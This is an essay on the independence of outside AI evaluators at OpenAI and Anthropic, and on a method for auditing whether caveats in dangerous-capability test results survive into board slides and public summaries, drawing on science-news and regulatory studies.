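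Under Apollo Research's terms, which Mowshowitz also quotes, OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but it cannot request them merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly is an essential part of the pilot.

The rule on conversations is stricter. Apollo can't publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it affects the conclusions. The rule keeps unverified remarks out of a public report, but it also makes unwritten caveats harder to publish. A tester's remark that the prompts were rushed may exist only in conversation, and OpenAI would have to confirm it before Apollo could publish it.

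Critics thought the arrangement fell well short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an OpenAI employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, the assessors have to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

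Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work than assessment. That description seems fair, because the main readers of Goodfire's part are OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's contribution could still improve OpenAI's safety work, but a director shouldn't count it as an independent check.

### Delay, leaks and dependence

Outside review is slow compared with the pace of releases. METR published its disagreement 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned, and four days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Under Anthropic's policy, reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the trust. The executives have normally approved it by then, in which case the reviewers' comments can't influence that approval. The company hopes to have reviews finished before the board looks at a report, and may require this later.

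OpenAI published the system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 less than 11 weeks apart, while Apollo's pilot will last four months. A company can't use an assessment that long to decide whether to release a particular model, but an attached dissent is much faster. A long assessment can still find faults in tests and monitors that the company will use again, which is a good reason for embedded assessors to focus on those. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns.

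More access also means more people who could leak training methods or the details of a dangerous capability. Working on the company's premises with its equipment reduces this risk, and GovAI counts stronger security as one advantage of embedding over other kinds of deep access. But a company can cite the risk of leaks when it redacts evidence or restricts conversations, and outsiders can rarely check whether the reason is genuine.

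Dissent can become a formality. During the Vietnam War, President Johnson's advisers came to treat George Ball, the senior official who opposed escalation, as the in-house devil's advocate. They listened politely, felt they had considered the other side and carried on. In experiments published in 2001, Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people thought more creatively about a problem when someone really disagreed with them than when someone played devil's advocate. A company that requires one dissent per report will probably get one, but it may learn more by asking who actually disagrees and answering them. People who think an objection changes nothing tend to stop making it, as Reitzig and Maciejovsky's experiment with ideas suggested.

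Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises the same concern about outsiders, that their work may achieve little if it has little influence on decisions. The four pilots have barely started, so nobody yet knows how much influence it will have.

The best evidence on what happens when reviewers depend on the companies they review comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution auditors whom the factories chose and paid. These auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had someone repeat a sample of their measurements. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit, and the factories began to pollute less.

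The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Nothing suggests that the AI evaluators falsify anything, and METR's disagreement with Anthropic is evidence of candour. But evaluators rely on companies for access, which they may need more than money, and the companies choose whom to invite. For example, Transluce's fuller assessment of OpenAI in 2027 depends on terms the two have yet to agree. Having Anthropic's trust approve reviewers is a small step towards the Gujarat system. A larger step would be to have a regulator or a shared fund assign them, though there would be few qualified organisations to choose from.

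## Checking whether the caveats survived

An internal auditor or outside assessor can check how well a company's reports preserve caveats by tracing one result through every document that mentions it. Nobody appears to have published such an audit of an AI company's internal documents. The comparison between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report comes closest, but it covered only the last step in the chain of documents.

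IAASB's *ISA 810 (Revised), Engagements to Report on Summary Financial Statements* covers a similar job in accounting, where the auditor of a company's full accounts also reports on a summary of them. The Australian edition, AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 810 Engagements to Report on Summary Financial Statements* (2016), has the auditor check the summary's figures against the full accounts and judge whether it contains enough "so as not to be misleading". If the auditor's opinion on the full accounts was not clean, the report on the summary must include additional elements. AUASB's *Application and Other Explanatory Material* warns that misleading omissions are more likely when no established criteria exist for preparing the summary. No such criteria seem to exist for summaries of AI evaluations, so an auditor would first have to write some.

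### The procedure

1. List every caveat in the original test report, and ask the tester whether the report left any out.
2. Before opening any later document, mark the caveats that could reverse the decision. Note whether each caveat suggests that the model is more or less dangerous than the result implies.
3. Collect every later document that mentions the result, including drafts, slides and emails. Record when the author wrote it and which source the author worked from.
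4. Have two people score each caveat in each document as intact, weakened or absent, without seeing each other's scores.
5. Calculate how far the two agreed, then settle the differences.
6. Ask the author of each document why a caveat changed.
7. Ask the decision-makers, without notes, what would make the conclusion wrong.

Whoever does the check has to mark the important caveats before reading the later documents, because someone who already knows which caveats went missing may decide that they weren't important. Collecting the documents is easier if each claim already points to its evidence, as in the decision record that Palia and colleagues propose.

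A caveat is intact if readers can still learn from it which conclusion to doubt and in which direction that conclusion may be wrong, even if the wording has changed. It is weakened if it mentions the problem but leaves out either of these.

Scorers need to read each document as its audience would, and not just search for missing sentences, because a text can keep every sentence and still lose a caveat. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, outside experts reviewed the safety recommendations in a US Interior Department report, but not the six-month halt to some deepwater drilling that its summary also recommended. The department's Office of Inspector General compared the drafts in *Federal Moratorium on Deepwater Drilling* (2010). In the version that the department emailed to the White House, the statement about expert review came directly after the safety recommendations.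 In the versions that came back less than three hours later, it came directly after the halt. The investigators found that this change left the distinction between the reviewed recommendations and the unreviewed halt "effectively lost".

### Sixty attempts and six caveats

In the invented network test, the model failed all 60 attempts, but its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent, above the company's threshold of 20. Suppose the tester's report has six caveats, and the auditor follows them into a risk memo, a board slide and a public summary. The slide reads:

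> The model failed all 60 attempts to break into simulated networks, which are simpler than real ones. The version we tested almost never refuses, unlike the one we plan to release. The sample was limited, and we have little data on cost.

| Caveat | Suggests the model is | Could reverse the decision? | Risk memo | Board slide | Public summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, no added tools | More dangerous | Yes | Intact | Absent | Absent |
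| Six tries at each of only ten networks | More dangerous | Yes | Intact | Weakened | Absent |
| Three more weeks of training since the test | More dangerous | Possibly | Intact | Absent | Absent |
| Simulated networks are simpler than real ones | Less dangerous | No | Intact | Intact | Weakened |
| Tested version almost never refuses | Less dangerous | No | Intact | Intact | Intact |
| No record of how long each attempt took | Either | No | Weakened | Weakened | Weakened |
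| **Score** | | | 5.5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| **Decisive caveats** | | | Pass | Fail | Fail |

An intact caveat scores one point and a weakened one scores half a point. Of the four points lost along the chain, 2.5 were lost between the memo and the slide, so the auditor should check that step first.

The score doesn't reliably show whether the board could make a good decision. A different slide could also score 3 of 6 by keeping the first two caveats intact, weakening the third and the last, and dropping the other two. But directors who read that slide would know that a skilled attacker might push the model over the threshold. A slide that lost only the caveat about the prompt would score 5 of 6 and might still lead them to approve ordinary safeguards by mistake.

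The decisive caveats therefore need a separate pass-or-fail check, and a document should pass only if all of them are intact. A weakened caveat counts as a failure because a director who reads "the sample was limited" won't learn from it that the success rate could be above 20 percent. The average is still useful for comparing teams or seeing whether a company's reports improve over the years.

### Studies that followed claims into the news

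Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014) used a similar method to track how health research reaches the public. In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press*, they compared 462 press releases from British universities with the original papers and 668 news stories. They rated the strength of each main claim on a seven-point scale, on which "might increase" ranked below "can increase", which ranked below "increases". The paper's claim was the baseline, whether or not it was right. A third of the press releases on correlational research made a stronger causal claim than the paper. When the press release exaggerated in this way, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it didn't.

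*Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up that added press releases from journals, found that about 46 or 47 percent of news stories included a caveat when the press release had one, compared with about 9 or 10 percent when it didn't. Putting a caveat in the press release seems to help, but more than half of the stories based on press releases with caveats still lacked one after a single handover. The study was observational. It also recorded only whether a caveat was present, so a story that replaced an important caveat with a trivial one would still have counted as including one. Press releases with caveats got no less coverage than those without.

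Such studies may also change how people write. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* reports that overstatements became less common after the research appeared. The timing alone can't show that the research caused the decline.

### How far two scorers agree

For the 2014 study, a second person recoded more than a fifth of the material and agreed with the first 91 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.88. In the 2016 study, agreement was 98.3 percent and kappa was 0.97.

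Agreement was much lower in *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (Wührl, Wright and colleagues, 2024), where crowdworkers with relevant degrees judged 800 findings from papers and the matching reports in news or tweets. When they rated how certain each finding sounded, the average kappa was only about 0.2. The main reason is probably that Sumner's coders followed a detailed protocol tied to particular wordings, while the crowdworkers had to rely more on their impressions. An AI company without written scoring rules should expect agreement closer to the crowdworkers'. Wührl and colleagues also found in pilot studies that agreement was very low when people judged several kinds of distortion at once, so checkers may agree more if they follow one caveat through all the documents before starting on the next.

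The three documents in the network example require 18 judgements. Suppose one scorer gives the ratings in the table, which are 8 intact, 5 weakened and 5 absent. The other agrees on 15 but rates two of the weakened caveats as intact and one as absent. If each had handed out the same numbers of ratings at random, they would have agreed about 37 percent of the time, so:

κ = (0.833 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.370) ≈ 0.74

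With only 18 judgements, the true figure could easily be 0.5 or 0.9, although this one looks respectable. The overall figure also doesn't show that the scorers agreed on just two of the five caveats that the first scorer had called weakened. The auditor should report agreement for that category separately, because its rules are the most likely to be unclear. If the scorers still disagree about a decisive caveat after discussing it, the document should fail, since a director could easily be as unsure as they are.

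Sumner's coders needed three to four hours to code each paper along with its press release and news stories. A company could hardly audit every result this thoroughly, but it could audit a few randomly chosen results for each major release.

### Asking the authors why

Some omissions are justified. The slide could leave out the three weeks of training if the company had since repeated the test on the final version, because the caveat would no longer be true. The public summary could leave out a detail that would help an attacker, provided it still gave the direction and rough size of the error. In each case the auditor should ask for something the author wrote or received at the time, such as the new test result. A reason the author thinks of during the interview is much weaker evidence.

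"There wasn't room" is the hardest answer to judge, and the best way to check it is to look at what the author did include. The board slide includes the caveat that the tested version almost never refuses, which could not have changed the decision, but omits the caveat about the prompt, which could have. The loss therefore looks like erosion, whatever the author intended. The auditor records everyone's sources because an author who had only the slide to work from can't be blamed for caveats that were already missing.

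Interviews show more about the circumstances of an edit than about the motives behind it. Officials told the Office of Inspector General that they had edited the drilling summary in a rush and never noticed the implication. The drafts showed which edit created the implication, but not whether anyone had intended it. One of the experts said he did not know whether anyone had.

### Whether the losses lean towards reassurance

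On the board slide, the three caveats that suggest more danger scored half a point out of three, while the two that suggest less danger scored two out of two. This is suspicious but weak evidence of bias, because if the author had dropped two of the six caveats at random, both would have been ones that suggest more danger in a fifth of cases (3 of the 15 possible pairs).

Many releases together can provide stronger evidence. Suppose an auditor examines 20 and finds that 16 lost a larger share of the worrying caveats, while 4 lost a larger share of the reassuring ones. If each release were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur in about one in 85 such audits. The auditor should count releases, not individual caveats, because caveats on the same page tend to survive or disappear together.

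The surviving caveats can also favor one side because a good writer dropped the minor ones first, so the comparison is fairest among caveats that the auditor rated equally important before reading the later documents.

The auditor has to judge the direction of a change by its effect on the decision, because a writer can also reassure readers by adding doubt. The House Oversight Committee's *Oversight Committee Releases Report* (2007) describes at least 294 edits that White House officials made to a plan for climate research, either to stress uncertainty or to play down the human role in warming. Officials also changed a scientist's testimony that global warming "is playing" a role in stronger hurricanes to say that it "may play" one. An auditor who only counted lost hedges would have concluded that the text had become more careful. An AI company could do the same by adding "preliminary" to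 a firm finding that its model had crossed a threshold.

The climate count also shows why the scorers should not share a stake in the result. Government Executive's *House Dems accuse White House of censoring federal scientists* (2007) reported that committee Republicans called the draft report flawed, and AIP (2007) reported that the committee approved it on a party-line vote.

An auditor also shouldn't assume that every chain makes claims sound more certain. Pei and Jurgens (2021), in *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, matched 6,586 findings in abstracts with news reports and found that the news reports expressed less certainty than the abstracts. *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases* (2022) found the same for findings in abstracts, but found that journalists overstated findings from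 the papers' limitations sections. Both papers used software to estimate certainty. If the result about limitations sections applies to AI companies, writers are most likely to overstate the findings that most need care.

### AI tools for comparing versions

Ordinary software can show exactly which words changed between two drafts, but not whether a change matters, and it is little help when someone writes a new summary from scratch. AI models can compare texts by meaning, but they are much better at detecting additions than omissions.

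Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this with notes of medical consultations. They removed a known fact from some notes and added or altered one in others, then had AI judges compare each note with the transcript. Across eight judge setups, the judges scored notes with added or altered content below the correct version about 79 to 94 percent of the time. For notes with a missing fact, the figure was 50 to 63 percent, and guessing would have given 50. The lead author has an address at Composo, a company whose own judge was also tested and likewise did little better than chance on omissions.

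Results improved when the AI listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version of this method caught 24.6 percent of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7 percent of the complete ones. *One note in three* (2026) explains that the 24.6 percent is low partly because the method flags a note only if a critical fact is missing. Another version caught 36.9 percent and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent. Both versions missed facts that also appeared somewhere else in the note.

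A tool can also find more omissions simply by flagging more possible omissions. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), two smaller models detected only 10 to 15 percent of the items that researchers had removed from lists. A larger one detected 38 percent, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each list that was already correct.

The auditor has an advantage over these tools because people have already listed the caveats, so the AI can answer a specific question about each one, such as "Does this slide tell the reader that the testers used only one prompt?" *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes ready-made questions about certainty, such as whether a summary drops words like "may". The AI should see only the page the director will read. If it also sees the appendix, it may find the caveat there and mark it as present.

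Checking tools are still likely to have trouble with weakened caveats. *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on sorting medical statements into five levels of certainty. The model was right 78 percent of the time, and was worst at recognising statements that something was merely possible. At that rate, about four of the 18 judgements in the network example would be wrong. Newer models are probably better, but a company can test its own tool by deleting a caveat from a copy of the memo and seeing whether the tool flags the omission.

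Human scorers should take the same test. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, and about the same share of the omissions. People should still check every decisive caveat against the list themselves. They should look again when the AI flags a problem, and keep looking even if it reports that nothing is missing.

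### Asking the readers

A caveat on a slide helps only if the directors take it in. After the briefing, the auditor can privately ask each director to answer, without notes, "What would make this conclusion wrong?" Unlike a read-back during the briefing, this tests each director separately, and nobody corrects the answers until the auditor has them all. For the network test, "an attacker with better tools" would pass, while "It was a small sample" would earn half a point, as it did on the slide.

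Drug regulation offers a precedent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sometimes requires companies to test whether consumers understand a proposed label, according to its *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010). Such a study can go wrong if the main and secondary messages aren't specified in advance, according to the market research magazine Quirk's. The auditor has already specified these messages by marking the decisive caveats.

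The question has to be open. If the auditor asks, "Did you know that the testers used only one prompt?", most directors will probably say yes. Comparing their answers with the scores for the slide then shows what kind of failure occurred:

| | Director names the caveat | Director doesn't name it |
|---|---|---|
| **Intact on the slide** | The briefing worked | The director missed it, forgot it or didn't understand it |
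| **Absent from the slide** | The director learned of it some other way | The reporting chain lost it |

A director who can name the caveat may still have ignored it when voting, so the auditor should also ask how it affected their vote. Presenters may start coaching directors to give the expected answer, but a director who can recite the decisive caveat is at least better informed than one who can't.

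Boards are too small for percentages to mean much, and directors may dislike being tested, so the auditor could report only how many directors named each caveat. The best time to ask is before the vote, so that if only two of five mention the caveat about the prompt and tools, the chair can read it aloud and reopen the discussion.
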